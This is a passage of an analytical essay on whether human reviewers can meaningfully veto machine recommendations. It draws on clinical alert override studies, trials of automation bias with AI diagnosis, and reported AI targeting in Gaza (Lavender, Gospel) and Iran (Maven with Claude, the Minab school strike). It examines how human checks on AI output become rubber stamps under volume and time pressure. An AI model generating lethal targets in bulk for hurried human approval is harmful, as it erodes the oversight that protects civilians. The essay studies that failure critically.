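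Emergency clinicians overrode an alert 4 per cent of the time, while family and internal medicine clinicians overrode the same alert 52 per cent of the time. This difference supports tailoring alerts to roles, although the patients also differed. Some alerts reach the wrong person. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes one that prompts physicians to verify a patient's home medicines if they open the list before the pharmacist has finished with it. A physician's dismissal of that alert points to a design fault, but an override count would not distinguish it from other refusals.

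Many hospitals require clinicians to give a reason for overriding an alert, which slows them down. At Duke, inpatient alerts that took one click to close stayed open for just over two seconds, while those that required a typed or menu answer stayed open for about seven. This delay can shrink over time. When Duke introduced a new blood-pressure alert with a menu of explanations, clinicians spent a median of ten seconds on it for the first two months and six seconds from the third month on.

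The reasons clinicians give for overriding an alert are often poor evidence that they thought about it. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found that some of the options had nothing to do with drug interactions. Many committed the clinician to a later action, such as a blood test, that the software did nothing to arrange. Others left the matter to a colleague, who often could not see the note. In the 2025 study of kidney patients, 650 of the 742 overrides gave one of three reasons: the doctor would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Any of these could be good medicine, but they are also the easiest reasons to click, and somebody would have to check later whether the doctor did them.

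Staff rarely explain an override when the explanation is optional. *Evaluation of overridden drug utilization review (DUR) alerts* (2026) found that pharmacists wrote a comment for only 1.2 per cent of the drug-interaction alerts they overrode.

A hard stop is the most forceful remedy because it blocks the order altogether. A team led by Brian Strom at the University of Pennsylvania tested a slightly weaker version for the blood thinner warfarin and a common antibiotic, which can cause dangerous bleeding when taken together. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, calls it a "nearly hard stop." Clinicians could still prescribe both drugs, but only by certifying the need in a deliberately inconvenient way. The team randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to this alert or to the usual intervention by a pharmacist.

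In the hard-stop group, clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 111 of 194 alerts (57 per cent), compared with 20 of 148 in the other group (14 per cent). The ethics board stopped the trial after about six months because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed. None came to harm. The same board had at first rejected the study because it thought the hard stop was so obviously effective that denying it to the comparison group would be unethical.

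The trial counted every abandoned order as a success, even when the patient needed the drug, and this flaw matters for any system of vetoes. If the hard-stop group had behaved like the other group, about 26 of its 194 alerts would have led to an abandoned order. The stop therefore prevented roughly 85 extra prescriptions, against four known delays. The benefit outweighs the harm only if one delay is less than about 21 times as bad as one avoidable prescription of both drugs together, and the trial did not measure how many bleeds the stop prevented. The stop made clinicians more likely to abandon an order, but the trial did not show that they had become better at telling dangerous orders from necessary ones.

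### When clinicians follow AI advice

Newer medical AI proposes a diagnosis or marks a suspicious spot on an image, which is closer to what a military AI adviser does. In experiments with this kind of advice, the more common failure is following it when it is wrong.

Doctors ignore alerts but defer to AI, perhaps because people adjust to how often a system is right. Most prescribing alerts are irrelevant, so doctors get used to dismissing them and miss the valid one. They also get used to agreeing with a good diagnostic model, because it is usually right, and miss its errors. Timing may also contribute, because heeding an alert means changing a decision the doctor has already made, whereas AI advice often comes before the doctor has decided.

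Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews the best-known demonstration. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

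These results give a rough measure of discrimination. Inexperienced readers departed from about 20 per cent of the right suggestions and at least 20 per cent of the wrong ones, so they showed about zero discrimination. Very experienced readers showed at least 28 percentage points. Both figures are minimums, because a reader could reject a wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong rating. The test also had far more wrong suggestions than a working system would, and no patient's health depended on it.

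Missing advice can mislead people too. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71 per cent without the AI and 39 per cent with it. Human review of an AI's target list may have the same weakness if reviewers give no thought to buildings the AI has not marked.

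Training doctors to use AI has not reliably prevented them from deferring to it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six sets of suggestions. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent, while the others scored 84.9 per cent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points.

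Only half the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases may have been about twice the overall loss. The doctors also had more than 12 minutes per case, far longer than a Patriot crew has. But every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

Some of this deference would occur whether the advice came from a machine or a person. Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and it harmed their accuracy to a similar extent under both labels. Replacing software with a colleague therefore does not remove the problem, as the Vincennes captain's trust in his adviser illustrates.

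Deference is not universal either. In an earlier trial with 50 doctors, also in Sánchez's review, access to GPT-4 barely changed scores on difficult cases (76 per cent with it and 74 without). The model alone scored 92 per cent, so the doctors evidently did not benefit from much of its correct advice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) looked for signs of copying in real consultations and could not distinguish the notes of doctors whose patients had used the chatbot from those of other doctors. This suggests the doctors did not adopt its output wholesale, but the trial did not plant errors, so it provides little evidence of how they would have handled a wrong suggestion.

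A better procedure can help clinicians benefit from the advice. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 clinicians a version of GPT-4 that set its own analysis beside theirs, listed the disagreements and criticised each diagnosis. Clinicians scored 82 to 85 per cent with it and 75 per cent with conventional resources. Among those who answered before seeing the AI's analysis, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

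The clinicians' diagnoses also influenced the AI's. In a sample of cases, the AI's list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when it had been given them first, compared with 3 per cent when it had not. If an officer types an assessment into a similar system, the system's agreement may add almost no evidence that the assessment is right.

The largest trials show clear benefits. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women that Sánchez summarises, radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists, and had 44 per cent less reading to do. That result is for radiologists and AI together, so it does not show how often the radiologists caught the AI's mistakes.

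### Skill after routine use

A reviewer who relies on AI every day may also become worse at the task the AI does. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. Before the centres introduced AI detection, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of procedures. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4 per cent of procedures performed without AI.

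The study was not a randomised comparison of doctors with and without exposure to AI. Zhou points out that it did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) adds that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled over the same period, so the doctors may have been rushed. The change in patients is a less likely explanation, because more of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, and that should have raised the rate.

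Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. Overall, the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 29.7 per cent of procedures before the AI was introduced and 30.0 per cent after it was removed. Less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI, but showed no clear gain or loss afterwards.

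Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures during the same weeks, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The effect could be a temporary drop in vigilance that disappears when people know they are on their own. Or the experienced Norwegians may never have come to depend on the AI, which had not improved their results.

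Even a temporary effect is a problem for a veto. An officer reviewing AI recommendations resembles the Polish doctors more than the Norwegians, because the AI is present throughout and the officer has to stay alert anyway. If the effect is temporary, an annual exercise without the system might test a skill that officers have when working alone but do not use when reviewing.

### How far the comparison with command holds

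Clinical alerts resemble AI recommendations in military command in three ways. In both settings, a reviewer may face many messages, few of which need anything other than the usual response, and a long run of routine ones encourages a routine answer. The messages also interrupt other work. A doctor gets a pop-up halfway through an order, and while his ship was fighting gunboats, the Vincennes captain heard that an aircraft was descending. The harm from a wrong refusal also varies from case to case. Delaying an antibiotic can be trivial for one patient and dangerous for another, and the harm likewise differs between a possible airliner and a ballistic missile.

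Clinical alerts most closely resemble military software warnings against an action that people have already proposed, such as those that staff reportedly bypassed before the Minab strike in Iran. The trials of AI advice are a better guide to software that proposes the action itself.

A drug interaction does not change to escape detection, so a clinical alert's false-alarm rate last year is a reasonable guide to its rate this year. Past rates are less reliable in military command, where an enemy can imitate a civilian aircraft, send false signals or flood a command post with decoys, and may do so because reviewers have learned to trust a certain pattern.

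Many prescribing decisions are also reversible. A doctor can override an alert, order a blood test and stop the drug the next day if the result is bad. Reviewers may therefore judge an override appropriate because monitoring follows it, even when the warning was accurate. An officer has only a few seconds in which to abort a missile, and cannot approve a strike provisionally.

Hospitals usually find out what happened after an override, because the patient stays in their care and leaves a record. Individual doctors learn from these outcomes slowly. Edrees and colleagues found 5.1 harmful drug reactions per 100 overrides, so a doctor will see most overrides pass without trouble and may conclude that the warnings were worthless. In a review of 44 studies of drug-interaction alerts, only five examined what happened to patients. But a hospital can still check its charts, as Park and colleagues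 did. A military force may never reach the building it hit, and it is even less likely to learn whether a target that an officer refused to strike was a real one.

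## Target lists approved at speed in Gaza and Iran

No outsider can audit overrides of the AI advisers that the Israeli military used in Gaza from October 2023 and the American military used in Iran from February 2026, as researchers did in hospitals. Most of what the public knows comes from anonymous officers and officials who spoke to journalists. They said that in both campaigns software proposed targets in bulk and people approved them quickly. Their accounts bear on whether those people had the authority to stop an action and independence from the machine's data, both of which an effective veto requires.

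### Lavender and the Gospel

The journalist Yuval Abraham described two Israeli targeting systems in +972 Magazine, an outlet run by Israelis and Palestinians. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack, while Lavender marks people. Abraham's *Lavender* (2024) relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and had first-hand experience of AI targeting. They said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. In the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 people.

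According to these officers, the army adopted Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand. The sample suggested that Lavender was right about a person's link to Hamas roughly 90 per cent of the time. From then on, officers could approve people labelled as junior militants as targets without examining the intelligence behind the label. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each name and having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Officers mainly checked that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women.

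If the error rate in the sample held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on it. Checking that each target was male would have caught few of these errors. The officers' examples of mistakes included people who shared a militant's name or were using a militant's old phone, and most such errors would pass the check. Suppose that Lavender marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and that ten of those 100 are women. A reviewer who rejects only the ten women rejects 10 per cent of the wrong targets and none of the correct ones, a discrimination of 10 percentage points. Of the 990 approved targets, 90 are still wrong, or 9.1 per cent, compared with 10 per cent without a review.

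The 90 per cent figure also comes from a sample of one version of the list, so it is weak evidence of how accurate a longer version would be. One officer told Abraham that the number of targets kept changing, because it depended on where the army set the bar for counting someone as a Hamas operative. Lowering the bar adds people with weaker scores, and mistakes are likely to be more common among them.

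The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces could attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's own further restrictions.

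This dispute is partly about words, since a database can also hold scores. The important disagreement is over whether analysts carried out the independent examination that the directives required. The officers are credible when they say that some of them did not, because the admission reflects badly on them, but six people cannot show how common this was across an army. Neither side has published how many of Lavender's names analysts rejected, or how many of those rejections were correct, so outsiders cannot estimate how well the analysts told correct names from incorrect ones.

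If the officers' accounts are accurate, each officer could refuse a target, but their superiors had already accepted that about one in ten targets would be wrong. Wood would probably count that human decision as control exercised in advance. But the army cannot present the 20-second check as a further safeguard, because the check only applied the policy those superiors had set. The policy may also explain why these officers behaved so differently from the Israeli military personnel in Shereshevsky's experiments, who were reluctant to rely on software and had not been ordered to adopt its output.

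Critics of the Gospel have worried most about the number of targets it produces. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said that the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that an AI-assisted unit could produce 100 in a day. The military's website described the aim as a complete match between the Gospel's recommendation and the identification made by a person. A complete match is good only if both are right, and a reviewer can also produce one by copying the machine. A unit that aims for agreement may also come to see rejecting a recommendation as a fault.

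### Maven's part in the Iran campaign

The American campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports that during planning Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Two anonymous people familiar with Maven's use told the newspaper that combining it with Claude had turned weeks of battle planning into real-time operations. By 11 March, Central Command had hit 5,500 targets, or about 450 a day.

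The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The published accounts do not show that these were the same targets the military struck, although the numbers are close. The United States had been preparing target lists for a war with Iran for decades. Staff added hundreds of locations in the last weeks, according to one of the Post's sources, and nobody has said publicly what share of the final list came from software.

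Every target, whatever its origin, needed vetting and a commander's approval, usually at three-star level, a former senior defence official told the Post. Each entry in the database of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the Pentagon with military intelligence, also has an agency responsible for keeping it current. Three other people familiar with the process said that some older targets may not have been vetted again before the war, given its speed and scale.

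### The strike on the school in Minab

One of those targets was the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school building in Minab, a city in southern Iran. Missiles hit it late on the morning of 28 February, while parents were arriving to collect their children because the war had begun.

The best-documented death toll comes from Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian casualties. It identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. The local prosecutor lowered the Iranian figure from 168 to 156 in April, and the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran counted at least 156, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). Some early reports, citing Iranian officials and state media, gave at least 175.

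The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible for the attack. Its sources were anonymous officials and others familiar with the findings, who were also anonymous. President Trump first blamed Iran and in late June still said "I don't think it was us", according to AP (2026). In July he told Fox News that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible.

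The UN mission published its findings in September. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) quotes the mission's conclusion that the school building "was the intended point of impact". The mission ruled out a stray missile and collateral damage from an attack on the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base. It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, which raises the separate question of legal responsibility. The finding about the point of impact means that the weapon worked as intended and the mistake lay in the choice of target, but it does not mean that anyone at Central Command knew the building was a school.

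### How the wrong label survived

The school building had once belonged to the base, and journalists traced its conversion on satellite images. The last image in the table comes from a CNN investigation published on 7 July, which Yuan (2026) summarises for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*.

| Date of image | What it shows |
|---|---|
| 2013 | The school building and the base share one compound |
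| By early 2016 | A barrier separates them, and the school has its own entrances |
| 2017 | The school has an outdoor play area |
| 2022 | New walls separate a medical clinic from the buildings around it |
| December 2025 | People appear to be playing in the school yard |

People briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times that the DIA still had the building coded as a military target when it passed the data to Central Command, where officers used this outdated information to create the coordinates for the strike.

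An analyst noticed the change and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. An anonymous US official similarly told AP that the analyst's discovery did not spread far enough between agencies and that the people developing targets did not know the building was a school. Staff reviewed the site several times without correcting the entry. Senator Tim Kaine complained to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" (Kaine, 2026).

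Accounts differ on how old the information was. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the imagery was seven years old, while Yuan says the intelligence on some targets, including the school, was a decade old. Both could be right if the database entry was older than the pictures. But a picture from 2019 would have shown the barrier, the separate entrances and the play area, so if reviewers used one, its age alone cannot explain their mistake. They may have looked at a site listed in the database as a naval facility and seen nothing that made them change the label, much as the crew of the Vincennes took a mismatch in the flight schedule as a sign that the aircraft was not an airliner.

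In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had pointed out long-standing deficiencies in the database. The older system, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one.

Every lawyer, commander or additional reviewer who relied on that entry was in the same position as reviewer D. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little independent information and perhaps only seconds to find any, but in the Minab case recent satellite images existed, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. A reviewer needed a reason to look outside the database and some time to do it.

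### Warnings without the power to stop a strike

CNN's three anonymous sources said that senior commanders were warned that intelligence on targets in Iran was years old and, as Common Dreams quotes the report, "needed to be re-vetted". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts appeared in the platform on which staff developed targets. According to Yuan's summary, users were told in both MIDB and MARS that they had to update the information on Iranian targets before using it. The commanders went ahead anyway, which two of the three sources attributed to "expediency" in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. Those two sources said it contributed directly to the strike on the school.

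If this account is correct, the commanders overrode the machine rather than failing to veto it. The Army's standing explanation for the Patriot accidents, that crews trusted the machine too much, would not explain their decision.

The warning may still have been a poor one. It seems to have covered a large number of Iranian targets, and officers cannot use a warning that appears beside most entries on a list to identify which of them is a school. They may have ignored it, as doctors ignore alerts that are frequent and usually irrelevant. No source has reported how many targets carried the warning or how many of those were wrong, so it is impossible to say whether the commanders overrode it indiscriminately or had grounds for trusting some entries more than others.

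Yuan reports that Pentagon leaders kept pressing junior officers for targets, so analysts first updated the entries for those that seemed most dangerous to American forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Many lower-priority entries had still not been updated when the war began.

That order makes military sense, but it leaves civilians exposed. A missile aimed at a mobile launcher using out-of-date data will probably hit empty ground, but one aimed at a building will hit whoever uses the building now. Low-priority fixed targets can also wait most easily. Suppose that destroying a school is 1,000 times as bad as postponing an attack on a naval storehouse by a day. Under the rule for refusing, an officer should postpone the attack once the chance of a mistake exceeds about 0.1 per cent. Commanders could object that surprise matters on the first day, because people and equipment will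 have left the base by the second. If that makes the delay ten times as bad, the threshold rises to about 1 per cent, which is still hard to meet for an entry that nobody had updated in years.

Military procedure did not require anyone to apply such a standard. The Decoder explains that American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. It remains unclear whether Central Command carried it out for Minab.

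The Minab warnings called for another check, but no one was required to carry it out. A nearly hard stop, like the one in the warfarin trial, would have blocked a strike on each outdated target until a named person had checked it against recent images. It would also have delayed many valid strikes, and a sufficiently senior commander could presumably have switched it off.

The military had also reduced the staff who asked for such checks. Hegseth cut the civilian harm prevention teams by 90 per cent, according to Michigan Public (2026). These teams helped commanders confirm that targets were military and helped compile "no strike" lists of schools, religious sites and other protected places. Wes Bryant, who had worked at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre, told AP that the cuts ended its work on updating those lists. He told ProPublica that the centre now has "no mission or mandate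 or budget".

A good no-strike list would have been a second database with different errors, so if it had included the school, the conflict with the target list could have exposed the mistake. But Bryant also said the no-strike list was already out of date before the cuts, so keeping the staff might not have saved this school. A former Pentagon official, who spoke to AP anonymously, called the bombing a natural result of the staff cuts and Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. The evidence so far supports the weaker claim that the cuts removed people who might have caught the error.

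### Did AI cause the mistake?

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) attributes the strike to human error, whereas critics had blamed AI within days. The article draws on conversations with former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They said the base was a fixed target that people had probably put on a list long before, using satellite images and human intelligence, while the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. By their account, people then failed to notice changes in the images or to record public information about the school.

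Other reporting supports much of this. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and a former senior official told The Washington Post that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a target list. The same kind of mistake happened before such software existed. In 1999 the CIA, using old maps, mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the airstrike killed three people.

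Bloomberg later reported a larger role for AI, and *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises its investigation. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review said that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI all contributed to the strike. Erfan's headline is misleading because it mentions only AI. Bloomberg's sources also said that some personnel had expected Maven to flag stale data. Palantir has denied responsibility for the data.

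These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. Albergotti's sources mainly explain where the wrong label came from, and Bloomberg's also explain why nobody caught it. A person can enter the wrong label years before a war, and a colleague can later fail to check it because the software did not flag it. The second failure is an omission error, a form of automation bias. Palantir's denial can also be true without settling the matter, because although the DIA maintains the databases, Maven's designers decide whether its users can see how old an entry is.

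CNN's sources say commanders received warnings and bypassed them, which is harder to reconcile with staff expecting Maven to warn them. Perhaps the warnings appeared in MIDB and MARS but did not carry over into Maven. Someone working only in Maven would then have seen no warning and might have concluded that the data was current. Gettysburg's crew made a comparable mistake when they drew a conclusion from the silence of an IFF set that was not working. This explanation of the Maven warnings is only a guess, because no published account describes what each person saw on the screen.

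Speed may also have contributed to the strike. The school might well have been on an American target list without Maven, but it might not have been struck on the first day, along with more than 1,000 other targets, before anyone had updated its entry. Even when AI doesn't choose a target wrongly, it can make a mistake more likely by helping to produce a list that is too long for the available staff to check, which commanders can then decide to use in full. No official has shown that the list would have been shorter without Maven, so this remains only a plausible contributing cause.

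Albergotti argues that AI would probably have avoided this error, because it can compare many images or search the internet for a school. That is likely true of a system set up to do so, but one that reads only the official database would repeat any errors in its labels. Albergotti's sources said that human reviewers would normally look over a target in the last 24 to 48 hours and send anything odd for closer analysis by computer vision. They did not know whether anyone had requested this analysis for Minab. A reviewer who trusts the label would see nothing odd, and so would not request the analysis that could show the label is wrong.

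Some targeting experts therefore want software to compare every target automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatches to a person. This would help reviewer D more than another signature would, because it brings in evidence from outside the database. Since the strike, Maven has reportedly gained a feature for reviewing targets again. Its value will depend on whether the second review uses new images and whether the target stays off the strike list until someone finishes that review. A feature that only displays another warning would repeat the arrangement that failed, because a commander in a hurry may dismiss it.

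Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told The Washington Post that feeding a model "current and accurate data" had been the biggest challenge since the early days. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, although he said targeting had declined as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. Even with better software, commands would still have needed specialists who could recognise a doubtful entry and had the authority to hold it back.

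### An investigation that few could read

After a strike, American analysts normally assess the result in three stages. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit the intended target. In the third, usually done by the DIA, analysts examine all the relevant images and intelligence to establish what happened. Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites three anonymous sources who said the military finished the first two stages for Minab within a week. Nobody had ordered the third by early July.

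A US official gave CNN a different explanation, saying that the internal Pentagon investigation was meant to replace the third stage and had to be independent of the agencies involved in the strike. It is reasonable to keep the DIA from judging an error that may have begun in its own database. But one of Cohen's sources said that both reviews could have gone ahead at the same time, and the independent findings did not quickly reach the people who needed them. The investigators sent the findings to Central Command in April. The official said that the later delay reflected failures going back years, which needed further examination.

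The Pentagon had still not published the report by mid-October. Hegseth's advisers had told staff that it would be released after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). By comparison, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and give details after it killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

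The secrecy also limited what other commanders could learn from the Minab strike. Investigators had interviewed service members involved in it, and their findings could have helped other commanders avoid the same mistake. Cohen's sources said that Central Command allowed only a handful of officers to see the findings while American forces were still carrying out strikes in Iran.

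## How much time a judgement needs

The school in Minab could not move, so nobody had to strike it on the first morning of the war. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed a missile was coming at them. Both decisions were hurried, but only the crew's deadline seemed to come from an enemy weapon.

Review time is the time a human has to judge one recommendation, minus the time needed to carry out the decision. If a missile will hit in 40 seconds and the interceptor has to leave 25 seconds before impact, the crew has 15 seconds. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, write that a crew has about 15 seconds to reject a launch in Patriot's automatic mode. They consider that too short to both sort out false targets and establish by other means whether an aircraft is friendly.

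How much time a reviewer needs depends on what they have to find out. Some useful checks are very quick, such as asking aboard the Vincennes for the airliner's altitude.

### Deadlines set by the enemy and by headquarters

A command faces imposed time pressure when a threat, such as an incoming missile, sets the deadline. It can also choose time pressure by setting its own deadline, for example through a daily quota or a long target list for a campaign's opening day. It can relieve chosen pressure by waiting, adding reviewers or striking fewer targets. Amoroso and colleagues draw a similar distinction between inherent and induced scarcity of time.

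A fleeting target is harder to classify. Suppose a drone finds a militia commander's car five minutes before it enters a tunnel. The command did not choose the five minutes, but it can let the car go, and usually loses an opportunity rather than its own people. How long to wait then depends on the stakes. Using the earlier notation, with p for the chance that the recommendation is wrong, a further check is roughly worth the delay when

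p × c × Lw > (1 − p) × d × Lm,

where c is the chance that the check exposes an error and d is the chance that the delay loses the target. (This leaves out correct recommendations that the check would wrongly stop.) Say that one recommendation in ten is wrong, the check catches 60 per cent of errors, and a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a missed one. The command should then wait unless the delay is more than 60 per cent likely to lose the car. For a warhead, where letting it through may be nine times as bad as wasting an interceptor, even a 1 per cent chance of missing it is reason enough to fire at once.

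When an adversary also speeds up, some of the time pressure a force had chosen becomes imposed on it. If enemy launchers start firing and moving off within ten minutes instead of thirty, the force hunting them has less time. It still has as long as before to check a barracks, which doesn't move. Each side hurries partly because the other does, so Amoroso and colleagues want states to restrain the race itself as well as train the people caught in it.

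Time pressure that a commander cannot escape at the moment of decision can result from earlier choices. The captain of the Vincennes had little time once the airliner was close, but he had taken his ship under its flight path to chase gunboats. A battery sent to war without its communications equipment has less time to consult anyone. A command that calls its deadlines unavoidable should therefore have to show that it could not have avoided them a day or a month earlier.

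### Ten reviewers and a thousand targets

Chosen pressure can mostly be calculated by dividing the available review time by the number of targets. If a command has 1,000 proposed targets and ten reviewers who each work twelve hours without a break, the reviewers have 7,200 minutes in total, or 7.2 minutes per target.

| Time per target | One reviewer in 12 hours | Ten reviewers in 12 hours | Reviewers needed for 1,000 targets |
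|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 2,160 | 21,600 | 1 |
| 7.2 minutes | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 30 minutes | 24 | 240 | 42 |

One Israeli officer reported spending 20 seconds on each name Lavender generated. At that rate, a single reviewer clears 180 targets an hour. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, ten reviewers working 12 hours each can check only 240 targets a day.

Whether the force strikes the other 760 targets matters more than how the reviewers divide their time. Suppose 10 per cent of the targets are wrong and the reviewers are as good as reviewer C, who vetoes 60 per cent of wrong recommendations and 5 per cent of right ones. If the force strikes only targets that have passed a full check, it strikes about 215, of which about ten are wrong. If it also strikes the unchecked 760, it strikes about 975, of which about 86 are wrong, even though the reviewers have done the same careful work.

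Giving every target an equal 7.2 minutes may achieve little if the check depends on a new satellite image that takes half an hour to obtain and study. The command could instead screen all 1,000 targets for three minutes each, which would leave time for 140 full half-hour checks. That helps only if the screening identifies the doubtful entries, which a screener can't do from the database label alone.

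Unlike in this hypothetical day, staff in the Iran campaign had prepared many of the targets long before. Preparation time makes haste a weaker excuse, because the same ten reviewers could fully check all 1,000 targets in just over four days. Someone would still have to look again before the strike for anything that had changed.

Extra reviewers help less when one person has to watch everything at once. Cummings and colleagues describe an experiment in which operators supervised Tomahawk missiles in flight. The operators did significantly worse with 16 missiles than with eight or 12, whether the work came quickly or slowly.

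### What haste does to reliance on the machine

Researchers have tested the effect of time pressure by giving people a machine's advice and varying how long they have to decide. Most find that people rely on the advice more when hurried. The results differ on whether hurried people also accept more of the machine's mistakes.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reports the clearest increase in people following flawed AI advice when pressed for time. In one experiment, 316 people solved logic puzzles in which they prescribed medicines to sick aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a second-best one 20 per cent of the time and a wrong one 20 per cent of the time. Some participants saw a timer suggesting 60 seconds per puzzle. Among those who got the advice along with the puzzle, the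 timer raised the rate of following wrong or second-best advice from 41 to 59 per cent and cut the average time from 76 seconds to 41.

An earlier experiment by the same team, in which 159 people each worked both with and without the timer, found no significant rise. People who had worked with the timer first kept hurrying after it was gone. If officers do the same, a command that drops its quota after the first day may not get careful review back on the second.

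In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Each time, they did half the images against a ten-second countdown. Experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice in 19 of 280 assisted estimates without the countdown and in 19 of 280 with it, about 7 per cent in each case. But the mistakes made under the countdown were larger, missing the true figure by an average of 28 percentage points instead of 19. The 7 per cent rate also understates how often experts gave up a correct judgement when the advice was wrong, because the 280 estimates include cases where the AI was right.

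In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether each pair was the same person. Participants answered, saw the verdict of a system they knew was 92.3 per cent accurate, and answered again. They changed their answer in 17.7 per cent of the two-second trials and 14.8 per cent of the ten-second ones. When the system was wrong, its verdict cut their accuracy by 44 per cent in the two-second trials and 31 per cent in the ten-second ones. That difference was not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors at each duration, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

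Two abstracts report worse effects of time pressure. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft had people accept or reject advice on which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. Participants used the advice less accurately with 12 seconds than with 25, and making the system more transparent did not remove the loss. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to search X-rays of luggage. The aid offset the harm from time pressure only when its advice came after the person's own inspection.

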